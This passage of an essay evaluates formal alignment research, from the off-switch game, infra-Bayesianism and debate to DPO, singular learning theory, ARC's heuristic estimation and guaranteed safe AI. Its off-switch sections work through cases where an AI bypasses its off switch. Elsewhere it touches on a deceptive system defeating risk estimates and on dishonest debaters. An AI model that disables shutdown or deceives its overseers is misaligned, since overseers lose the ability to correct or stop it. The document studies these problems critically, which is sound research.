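A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In 2015 MIRI researchers tried to design a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the machine unsure what people want. In their game, a robot can take an action that may help or harm a human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

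Suppose, for illustration, that an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to +10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who never errs will block the harmful action, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot should leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot is also uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

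The result is more fragile if the human sometimes makes mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

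With equal stakes, the error rate in the last column is the robot's own chance of being wrong. The robot defers only to people it considers less likely to be wrong than itself. That is a sensible way to treat advice but a worrying property in an off switch, because people most need to switch off a robot when it is confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red button.

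Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because doubt beyond what the evidence supports makes it less useful. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. The paper also concedes that the human's decision is the only source of information in its game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what people want in some other way, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a similar objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can about human preferences, it has no further reason to defer.

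*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, arguing that the original's specific assumptions about both were usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argued that earlier versions were either incomplete as game theory or artificial. In its model, the human communicates preferences to the AI, which then chooses the action that seems best for the human.

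*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) undermines the original conclusion more, because the human in it can be perfectly rational. The human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Suppose an AI assistant wants to install an update. It knows whether a backup exists, and the human knows whether the server is busy, but they can't tell each other. There is a 50% chance that a backup exists and a 50% chance that the server is busy. On a quiet server the update is worth +10. On a busy one it is worth +1 with a backup and −10 without. A human who sees a busy server should stop the update, since its average value is −4.5. An assistant that knows there is a backup therefore expects 5 from waiting but 5.5 from going ahead, so it bypasses the switch even though its goals are exactly the same as the human's.

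The game has reached level 1 and, through these papers, level 3. Because its assumptions were explicit, critics could show precisely when its conclusion fails, which is an advantage over an informal argument for humble machines. The game has not reached level 2. It describes a robot that calculates the expected value of each option to a human. Developers do not build language models that way, so making such a model less certain would not necessarily make it easier to switch off.

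### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees that it will learn assume that the truth is among its hypotheses. But an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and other agents at least as complex. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to obtain guarantees without assuming that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

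In their theory, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Take a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits could be anything. An ordinary hypothesis would have to give probabilities for the odd bits too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set C of all probability distributions that obey the rule. The agent works out the lowest expected utility that each policy π could have under any distribution μ in the set, and picks the policy for which this is highest:

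max over π of (min over μ in C of E[utility | π, μ]).

Suppose the agent has two options for each pair of bits. It can bet on the odd bit and win or lose 10, or it can wait to see the odd bit and then bet on the even bit for a sure gain of 3. So far, nine in ten odd bits have been 1s. A Bayesian who treats this as a fixed frequency expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from betting on the odd bit, so it takes that bet. If an adversary is choosing the odd bits, it can make the Bayesian lose 10 every time. An agent using the worst-case rule takes the sure 3. If the frequency is fixed, this agent earns 5 less per round on average, but it can also hold a narrower hypothesis that includes the frequency and rely on it more as the evidence supports it.

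Economists and statisticians had used sets of probabilities and worst-case rules for decades. Much of the newer work is about how quickly an agent can learn under them. Theorists measure this by regret, which is the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the correct hypothesis from the start. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower limits on regret for a broad class of problems. In their framework, a hypothesis can consist of a prediction about one recommended action and none about the others. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy let a learner offer several answers at once. She showed that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes in N predictions either stays bounded or grows in proportion to √N or N.

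These theorems concern how much experience an agent needs, but an agent that needs little experience could still need an impossible amount of computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines the computing time needed for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Researchers have also begun to build such agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Classical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards to do well on average, is fairly easy to beat in a worst-case test. Beating the robust methods that engineers developed for uncertain environments would be stronger evidence.

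A different theory may solve part of the same problem without the worst-case rule. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studied an ideal predictor that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. The oracle randomises its answer where a definite one would create a contradiction. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, the best-known theory of ideal prediction, can fail to learn even the rule about repeated bits, although a normalised version succeeds. Kusum proved a limit on how far any computable partial rule can outperform her predictor on the bits the rule covers. The rule's total advantage in logarithmic score is at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant. The average advantage per bit therefore shrinks towards zero as the rule covers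 more bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses related oracles in a theory of agents that learn alongside other learning agents.

Another recent result strengthens the theory behind FairBot. A version of FairBot with limited resources cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, the copy cooperates only if the same search succeeds, and a bounded form of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that it does for large enough k. Andrew Critch's 2019 version of the bounded theorem assumed four things about how efficiently a proof system works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) instead proves what it needs for one specific proof system.

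Infra-Bayesianism is well established at level 1 and has some use at level 3, mainly by its founders and a small circle around them. The experiments bring it closer to level 2, but their method worked for agents built to follow the theory, which does not show that the theory describes the AI systems companies train.

### Whether the theories can be tested

In *Agent foundations*, Altair justifies doing without experiments by arguing that researchers in his field already know the relevant laws, namely the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for its laws, whereas these researchers want to know what the laws will produce. He argues that more data would not help someone who does not yet understand the data already available. His model is computer science, where Alan Turing worked out what machines can compute before anyone had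 built a general-purpose electronic computer, and other researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers.

Altair's critic replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat mathematical description. We need experience to know where even the theory of computation applies. For example, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time is of little use if the constants are too large for anyone to run it. Logical induction has a similar weakness, since its guarantees hold eventually and no one can calculate when. The critic also argued that more theorems cannot settle how far humans and AI systems resemble the agents in the theory, because that is an empirical question.

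Altair also points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions mostly right on the first try, but this example supports the critic, who wants agent foundations to include experiments with weaker systems. Enrico Fermi's group first built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite, none able to sustain a chain reaction, and measured how neutrons multiplied in each. Their success on the first full-scale attempt depended on these experiments.

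Researchers in the field disagree about whether the theory applies to current systems. One wrote that it is about humans, markets and language models as much as future superintelligence, and that theorists study ideal agents mainly because the mathematics for realistic ones does not exist yet. Someone who had given a university talk on agent foundations in Tokyo asked why nobody had looked for signs of logical induction inside ChatGPT, or checked whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian. Finding neither would also be informative, because the theories are supposed to apply to any sufficiently capable agent. Researchers who think today's models are not agents in the relevant sense could at least say how capable a system must be before the theory makes predictions about it.

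A newcomer to alignment research who had studied French philosophy at college compared the field to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst whose algebraic notation made his ideas look more precise than they were. The newcomer's example from alignment was a series of posts by Critch on "boundaries", which began with an employee keeping work and private life apart and ended with a formal definition based on Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that statistically separate the inside of a system from the outside. The newcomer doubted that the formula helped anyone understand boundaries better. Commenters objected that he was accusing the field of both too little rigour and too much.

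The two complaints are compatible if the proofs are rigorous but the symbols are only loosely connected to the world, which is what Romer meant by mathiness. But that label fits the three theories above badly, because each has explicit definitions that other researchers have used to prove where a result stops holding. It better fits arguments that move from a metaphor to a formula with no stated observation that would show the formula was the wrong one.

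### What later research took from it

Defenders say that agent foundations has also been useful in identifying problems that experimenters later investigated. One defender of what they called mathematical AI safety said this was true of many research programmes in machine learning, but named none until readers asked for examples, and then gave two. The first was that much of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, is meant to address worries about deceptive AI. The second was that theorists had predicted goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances, as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

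In the first example, the theory influenced people's motives more than their methods. Worries about deception gave people a reason to look inside networks, but their techniques came largely from earlier machine-learning research, including attempts to visualise what image classifiers had learned.

The second claim is partly right. The experimenters who demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in video games drew on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that MIRI researchers co-wrote. But its argument is mainly in prose, and it contains no important theorem. Goodhart's law comes from a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. It also fits the standard case poorly, because the agent in the coin game had received its reward for reaching the coin, which was what its designers wanted, so the measure itself was sound.

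In 2016, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed quantilizers, a fully formal way to limit the harm an agent does by pursuing an imperfect goal too hard. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking fraction q of the actions that a trusted source, such as a human, might take, rather than always choosing the best-looking one. If one in 1,000 of the human's actions would be disastrous and q is 10%, the risk of disaster is at most 0.001 / 0.1 = 1%, even if every disastrous action looks attractive. Developers limit optimisation in a similar way when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but that practice has its own roots in reinforcement learning, so the resemblance is not evidence that quantilizers influenced it.

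One reader objected that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law was not mathematical, and the author conceded that "foundational conceptual research" would be an acceptable name for it. Informal arguments could have raised the same questions, so the examples are a stronger case for funding people to think about future AI systems than for funding theorems.

Corrigibility is probably a better example than any of these. Its question and vocabulary have also spread much further than its mathematics. The MIRI researchers who named the problem failed to find a satisfactory utility function in 2015, but their paper prompted the work on the off-switch game, and AI developers now use the term to describe how a model should respond to correction.

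## Mathematics applied to real AI systems: what it has produced

Some formal work concerns neural networks and training methods that developers already use, rather than ideal agents. Researchers can test this work on existing models, so it should get past level 1 more often. Of five prominent lines of work, one contributed to a released model within seven months. Three of the others are older, and no released model is known to depend on them.

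### Direct preference optimisation

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably do what users ask. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed, with a few lines of algebra, that both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning are unnecessary.

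Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the model before this stage of training.

1. RLHF looks for the π with the highest average reward r(x, y), minus β times a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.
2. Earlier researchers had found the exact solution, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) means summing over every possible answer, so the formula looks useless in practice.
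3. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
4. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of preferences, makes the probability that people prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which therefore cancels.
5. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, this leaves a loss that a computer can easily calculate:

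−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Developers can reduce this loss by ordinary gradient descent on pairs of answers that people have already compared. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ is log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that people prefer the first answer. With β at 0.1, the same 80% would require the ratio between the two probabilities to change about a millionfold (4¹⁰). That is less extreme than it sounds, because a long answer's probability is a product of hundreds of smaller probabilities.

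Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) against PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. The dialogue test was less convincing, because the only PPO model the team tried was no better than an untuned model, so they compared DPO with a different method instead.

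The French company Mistral used DPO to train a version of its Mixtral model released in December 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. Other researchers adopted it just as quickly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as a way to avoid training a reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is entirely about DPO.

Later work also exposed a serious flaw in DPO. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the comparison. In 2024 Noam Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%. Many of the pairs consisted of two similar refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. Leaving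 out such pairs largely solved the problem. Meta had dealt with the same weakness by adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer directly.

Shusheng Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that carefully tuned PPO could beat DPO in dialogue and programming, so DPO's lasting advantage may be that it is simple and needs little computation. DPO is also less useful in newer training in which a program checks a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems, since there is no human preference to model.

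DPO has reached level 4, use in deployed systems, but it is limited evidence for the value of formal work. People adopted it as a training method that had done well in tests, so judged by its main product, it is arguably empirical work that rests on a good derivation. It also makes a model more likely to give the answers that raters prefer, including flattery if they prefer it, so it helps with alignment only as far as their preferences are sound.

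### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are an extreme case. The theory's learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly good parameter settings become scarce as one demands a better fit. For small ε, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

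If a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², a loss below 0.0001 requires w to be within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. The learning coefficients, written λ, are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a neural network it can be far lower. When λ is low, the solution is highly degenerate, which means that changing many of its parameters has little effect.

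Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner with n examples favours the region of parameter settings with the lowest value of approximately

n × (average loss) + λ log n.

The balance between the two terms changes as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.01 lower than solution B but a λ 10 higher. The learner selects B until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, and then switches to A, a change called a phase transition. If training a network involves similar switches, changes in λ might reveal when the network acquires a new ability or way of reasoning, including one its developers did not want.

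Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it in 2023. Their method starts from the trained parameters and takes small, noisy steps, with a pull back toward the starting point to keep them nearby. It then multiplies the average rise in loss by n/log n. The team tested the method on deep linear networks, a simplified type for which mathematicians have worked out the true λ, and it did well on networks with up to 100 million parameters.

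Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, several of them at Timaeus, a nonprofit devoted to this approach, published the best-known test on language models in 2024. They tracked the estimated λ while training a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and used the estimate's turning points to divide training into stages. The stages matched changes they could identify independently of λ. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later formed "induction heads", components that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

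Joar Skalse, then a doctoral student at Oxford, published a detailed criticism of the theory in 2023. Its supporters had suggested that it explains why neural networks generalise, or do well on inputs they have not seen. Skalse replied that it explains at most why learning favours functions with a low λ, not why those functions tend to be the right ones for real data. In principle, one could build a network in which the functions with the lowest λ were useless, and the same theorems would apply. He also objected that the results describe a Bayesian learner with a very large amount of data, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent on a finite amount.

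Researchers who use the theory have largely answered with the narrower claim that they can measure λ and see whether it tracks changes inside a network, whatever the full explanation of generalisation turns out to be. This is reasonable, but if gradient descent does not behave like a Bayesian learner, researchers can use the theorems to choose what to measure without any guarantee of what the measurement means. The estimates also depend on settings such as the size of the noisy steps, so comparisons within one network are more trustworthy than absolute values.

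Newer results test the theory on larger models and give it practical uses. Small changes to a degenerate solution's parameters do little harm, so rounding them should do little harm too. In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues found, as predicted, that the estimated λ in the Pythia family of language models was closely related to how far they could compress a model before its performance suffered. In early 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet used related measurements to choose training data. This let them speed up or delay the formation of induction heads in a small model and, in a toy task, influence which of two equally accurate algorithms the network learned.

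The compression result is a level 2 success, because the theory predicted something about systems its authors had not built. Singular learning theory has reached level 3 too, although a fairly small group does most of the research. It would reach level 4 only if a developer used it to catch or prevent a problem in a model that people rely on.

### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

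Developers mostly find out what a model does by running it on many inputs, which can easily miss rare behaviour. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that detecting a behaviour that occurs with probability p may take on the order of 1/p samples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights, using what it calls heuristic arguments.

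Number theorists already reason this way. Near a large number N, about one number in log N is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(log N)² pairs of primes that differ by two, or 5,200 pairs below a million. But they are not independent, since x + 2 is always odd when x is odd. Allowing for all such dependencies gives about 8,250 pairs, and the true count is 8,169. A heuristic argument starts by presuming independence, is corrected as people find more structure, and gives a good estimate without a proof.

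The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies this to catastrophes. Suppose an AI system causes one only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. However, the conditions may not be independent. A deceptive system could meet all three as part of a single plan, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would then be far too low. To address this, ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation of the network's structure, built by observing the network during training.

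*Competing with sampling* also set a standard for success, the "matching sampling principle". For any type of network, there should be an estimator that reads the weights and a short explanation and is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to define formally. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer offers the working rule that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

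Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this standard for one kind of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes numbers through successive layers of simple units. They wanted to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of an MLP with random weights, as a network has before training. For a single unit, calculus gives the average exactly. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006.

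For a whole network, they used a method called cumulant propagation.

1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its cumulants. These are the averages, the extent to which pairs of values vary together, and higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve.
2. Calculate how the first layer's weights and units change the cumulants, ignoring those above some order K.
3. Repeat this for each layer and read off the average at the output.

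The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, if a network is n units wide and has a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. Errors build up from layer to layer, though, so in practice the network's depth greatly affects accuracy.

| Hidden layers, at a width of 256 | How the weight-based methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
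| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse at the highest order tested (K = 4) |
| 32 (public contest) | The best entries were mostly variations of sampling |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that ARC's programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

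The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. Wu and colleagues' method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that.

The last row of the table comes from a contest that ARC ran in 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform for programming competitions. Entrants could use any method, and the judges scored accuracy within a fixed computing budget. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* is by an entrant who spent most of the first phase on estimates derived from the weights, after misreading a table as showing that these estimates were winning. When the entrant finally ran plain sampling through the official scorer, it was 4.4 times better. The final entry used an improved form of sampling.

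For the second phase, ARC made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (depth/width)^K. The change reduced depth/width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in their four-layer tests. This is a sensible way to find better algorithms, and ARC was open about it. But a good result in the second phase would be weaker evidence for the general principle, because the organisers chose the dimensions after seeing which methods had won.

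Trained networks are a much harder problem. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their signals stay close to a bell curve, and training can make particular departures from that curve important. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that ARC failed to reach that understanding of one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes an earlier attempt on language models, in which methods that used the weights beat plain sampling. Importance sampling, an established technique that samples the relevant inputs more often, did better than both.

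Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have been unusually frank about this. Winer writes that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* directs readers to a series of objections by David Matolcsi, who used to work there. But a former intern who had been a vocal critic wrote *steelmanning heuristic arguments* to take back part of the criticism.

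In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if it fails, this may well be clear within 6 to 12 months. The director also estimates that the next few years of work could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Such figures and a timeframe from a defender of formal work make claims about its benefits much easier to check. So far the demonstrated result is a theorem (level 1), confirmed by experiments on networks that have no practical use.

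### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. The three hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this hope precise. A judge with a single adviser can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who watches two ideal debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

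A board game shows why a second debater helps. Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win in ten moves, with 20 options at each. There are about ten trillion (20¹⁰) ways to play. If one debater proposes White's moves and the other picks the most damaging replies, the judge has to check only the one game they play. The first debater will have an answer to every reply if and only if White can force a win.

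The theorem assumes perfect debaters, and a perfect player may need an impossible amount of computation. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the resulting difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, for example, 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but if the judge asks where, the debater can only guess and will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. The judge can't accept the objection on its own, because someone could make the same objection to a sound argument.

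Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate.

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities to challenge as too high or too low.
4. The two debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

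The estimator can now give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being correct instead of having to find the false one. If errors in the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the mistake is has no good way to show that any one estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent needs.

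The guarantee requires the honest prover to have a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Several independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion would make a stable argument, but a chain of 1,000 essential steps would not, since lowering each step's probability by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to overturn the conclusion. The theorem therefore does not cover true claims whose only proofs are long and unstable, and nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety involve such claims.

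Experiments have tested simpler forms of debate, with mixed results. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might have been arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

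Debaters can easily help a judge who can't see a text by quoting from it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also used problems in mathematics, logic and programming, where the judge saw the same question as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate generally beat a single adviser, but did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. This is the more worrying comparison, because people will need help with superhuman AI when its reasoning is too hard for them, not merely when they haven't read a document.

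Research on debate continues, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several papers on it from that year. In one, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that AI debates helped people judge contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change better than a single AI adviser did. In another, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. The developer would have to show that the system has become good at debating, that good debating implies honesty, that the system will stay honest after release, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The theorems are relevant mainly to the link between good debating and honesty.

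Debate as an idea has reached level 3, because many experimenters have built on it. The theorems about debate have had less effect, mostly on how researchers design its rules. If an experiment showed that trained models that use an obfuscated argument lose under prover-estimator rules but not under simpler ones, that would be good evidence that the newer theorem describes real systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI

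David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Skalse, set out a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to prove that an AI system is safe before using it, which they divide into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

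In a simple example, the world model for a warehouse robot assumes that the robot needs at most one second and one metre to stop, and that people move at up to 2 metres per second. The specification forbids the robot from hitting anyone while moving. The verifier then has to prove that the robot always starts braking when a person is within 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 metres. The proof covers every speed and stopping distance within the assumed limits, so the model doesn't need to predict exactly what anyone will do. But the proof gives no protection if someone runs at 5 metres per second or spills oil on the floor.

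Verification already works well for some conventional software. Testers found hundreds of bugs in widely used compilers, which translate source code into machine code, but found no translation errors in the verified parts of a compiler called CompCert. An early success with neural networks came in 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues analysed networks for an experimental system that prevents aircraft collisions. They proved that most of these networks would not advise that the way was clear if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. However, each network had only 300 units, and the proof covered the networks' outputs, not whether aircraft would collide.

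Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for a general-purpose AI system. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and cannot establish that those symbols match the physical world. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need a detailed and accurate model of the human body. Proving that a chatbot is safe may be harder still, because much of the harm it could do depends on how people react to what it writes.

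A mathematical guarantee about a neural network can fail when the network runs on a real computer. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs on which a network broke a guarantee that a verifier had issued for it. The verifier had assumed exact arithmetic, whereas the computer running the network rounded its calculations.

Supporters reply that a model need not be complete if it allows for a range of possibilities where scientists are uncertain, as infra-Bayesianism does, and the system can hand control to a simpler backup when observations fall outside that range. This works if the range is narrow enough for the system to still do something useful. The warehouse robot could allow for people who run at 5 metres per second by braking at 6 metres, but it would never move if it had to allow for every conceivable accident. The proposal is therefore most plausible for narrow tasks with well-understood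 physics, such as running part of an electricity grid. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has paid for work of this kind.

Verifiers have improved fastest. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, a general proof language. Since AI systems now prove much harder theorems, the world model is probably the main obstacle.

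Verification has reached level 4 in ordinary software, mostly thanks to computer scientists who were not working on alignment. The distinctive claim of guaranteed safe AI is that one can prove useful limits on the harm a highly capable system does in the world. That claim has not yet reached level 1 for any such system.

### Why one line paid off so quickly

DPO addressed a problem that developers already had, whereas no developer had a comparable need for the average output of a random network. Rafailov and colleagues began with the objective already used in RLHF and tested their method partly on 170,000 rated dialogues that Anthropic had published. Developers could try DPO without accepting a new theory of AI, and it could save them money. It also had many potential users, since Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents at AI companies work on adjusting models' outputs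 in this general way.

A method that is easy to test is not necessarily useful. A contestant in ARC's contest could learn within weeks that a method was losing to plain sampling, but even the winning entry would have no immediate use. Testing does seem to speed up the research, though. *Competing with sampling* attributes most of ARC's progress in 2025 to adopting a goal that experiments could check. Guaranteed safe AI is much harder to test, because it depends on a good enough world model, and it is hard to know what result would show that nobody can write one.

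Luck is difficult to rule out as an explanation for DPO's success. The method works because a term that is impractical to compute cancels out, which happens only because the usual model of preferences depends on differences in reward. The selection effect that Altair's critic warned about applies here too, since researchers have derived many other training losses that hardly anyone remembers. The four levels also favour work like DPO by design, because a method meant for superhuman AI cannot be in use before such AI exists.

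Economists found with auctions and kidney exchanges that theory works best where people design what it describes, and that pattern fits these cases better than luck does. Developers choose the training objective, so a theorem about that objective applies to the systems they build. They also set a network's initial weights at random, and ARC's theorem holds for networks in that state. Training then produces structure that nobody chose, and ARC's estimates fail. Developers have partial control over debate, because they can set the rules but cannot ensure that every true claim has a stable argument. They have the least control with a world model, which must describe surroundings they did not design. ARC's attempt to handle trained networks will test this explanation. If its estimates begin to beat sampling on those networks, that will show that formal work can succeed on systems whose structure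 nobody chose.

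## Whether empirical alignment work passes the same test

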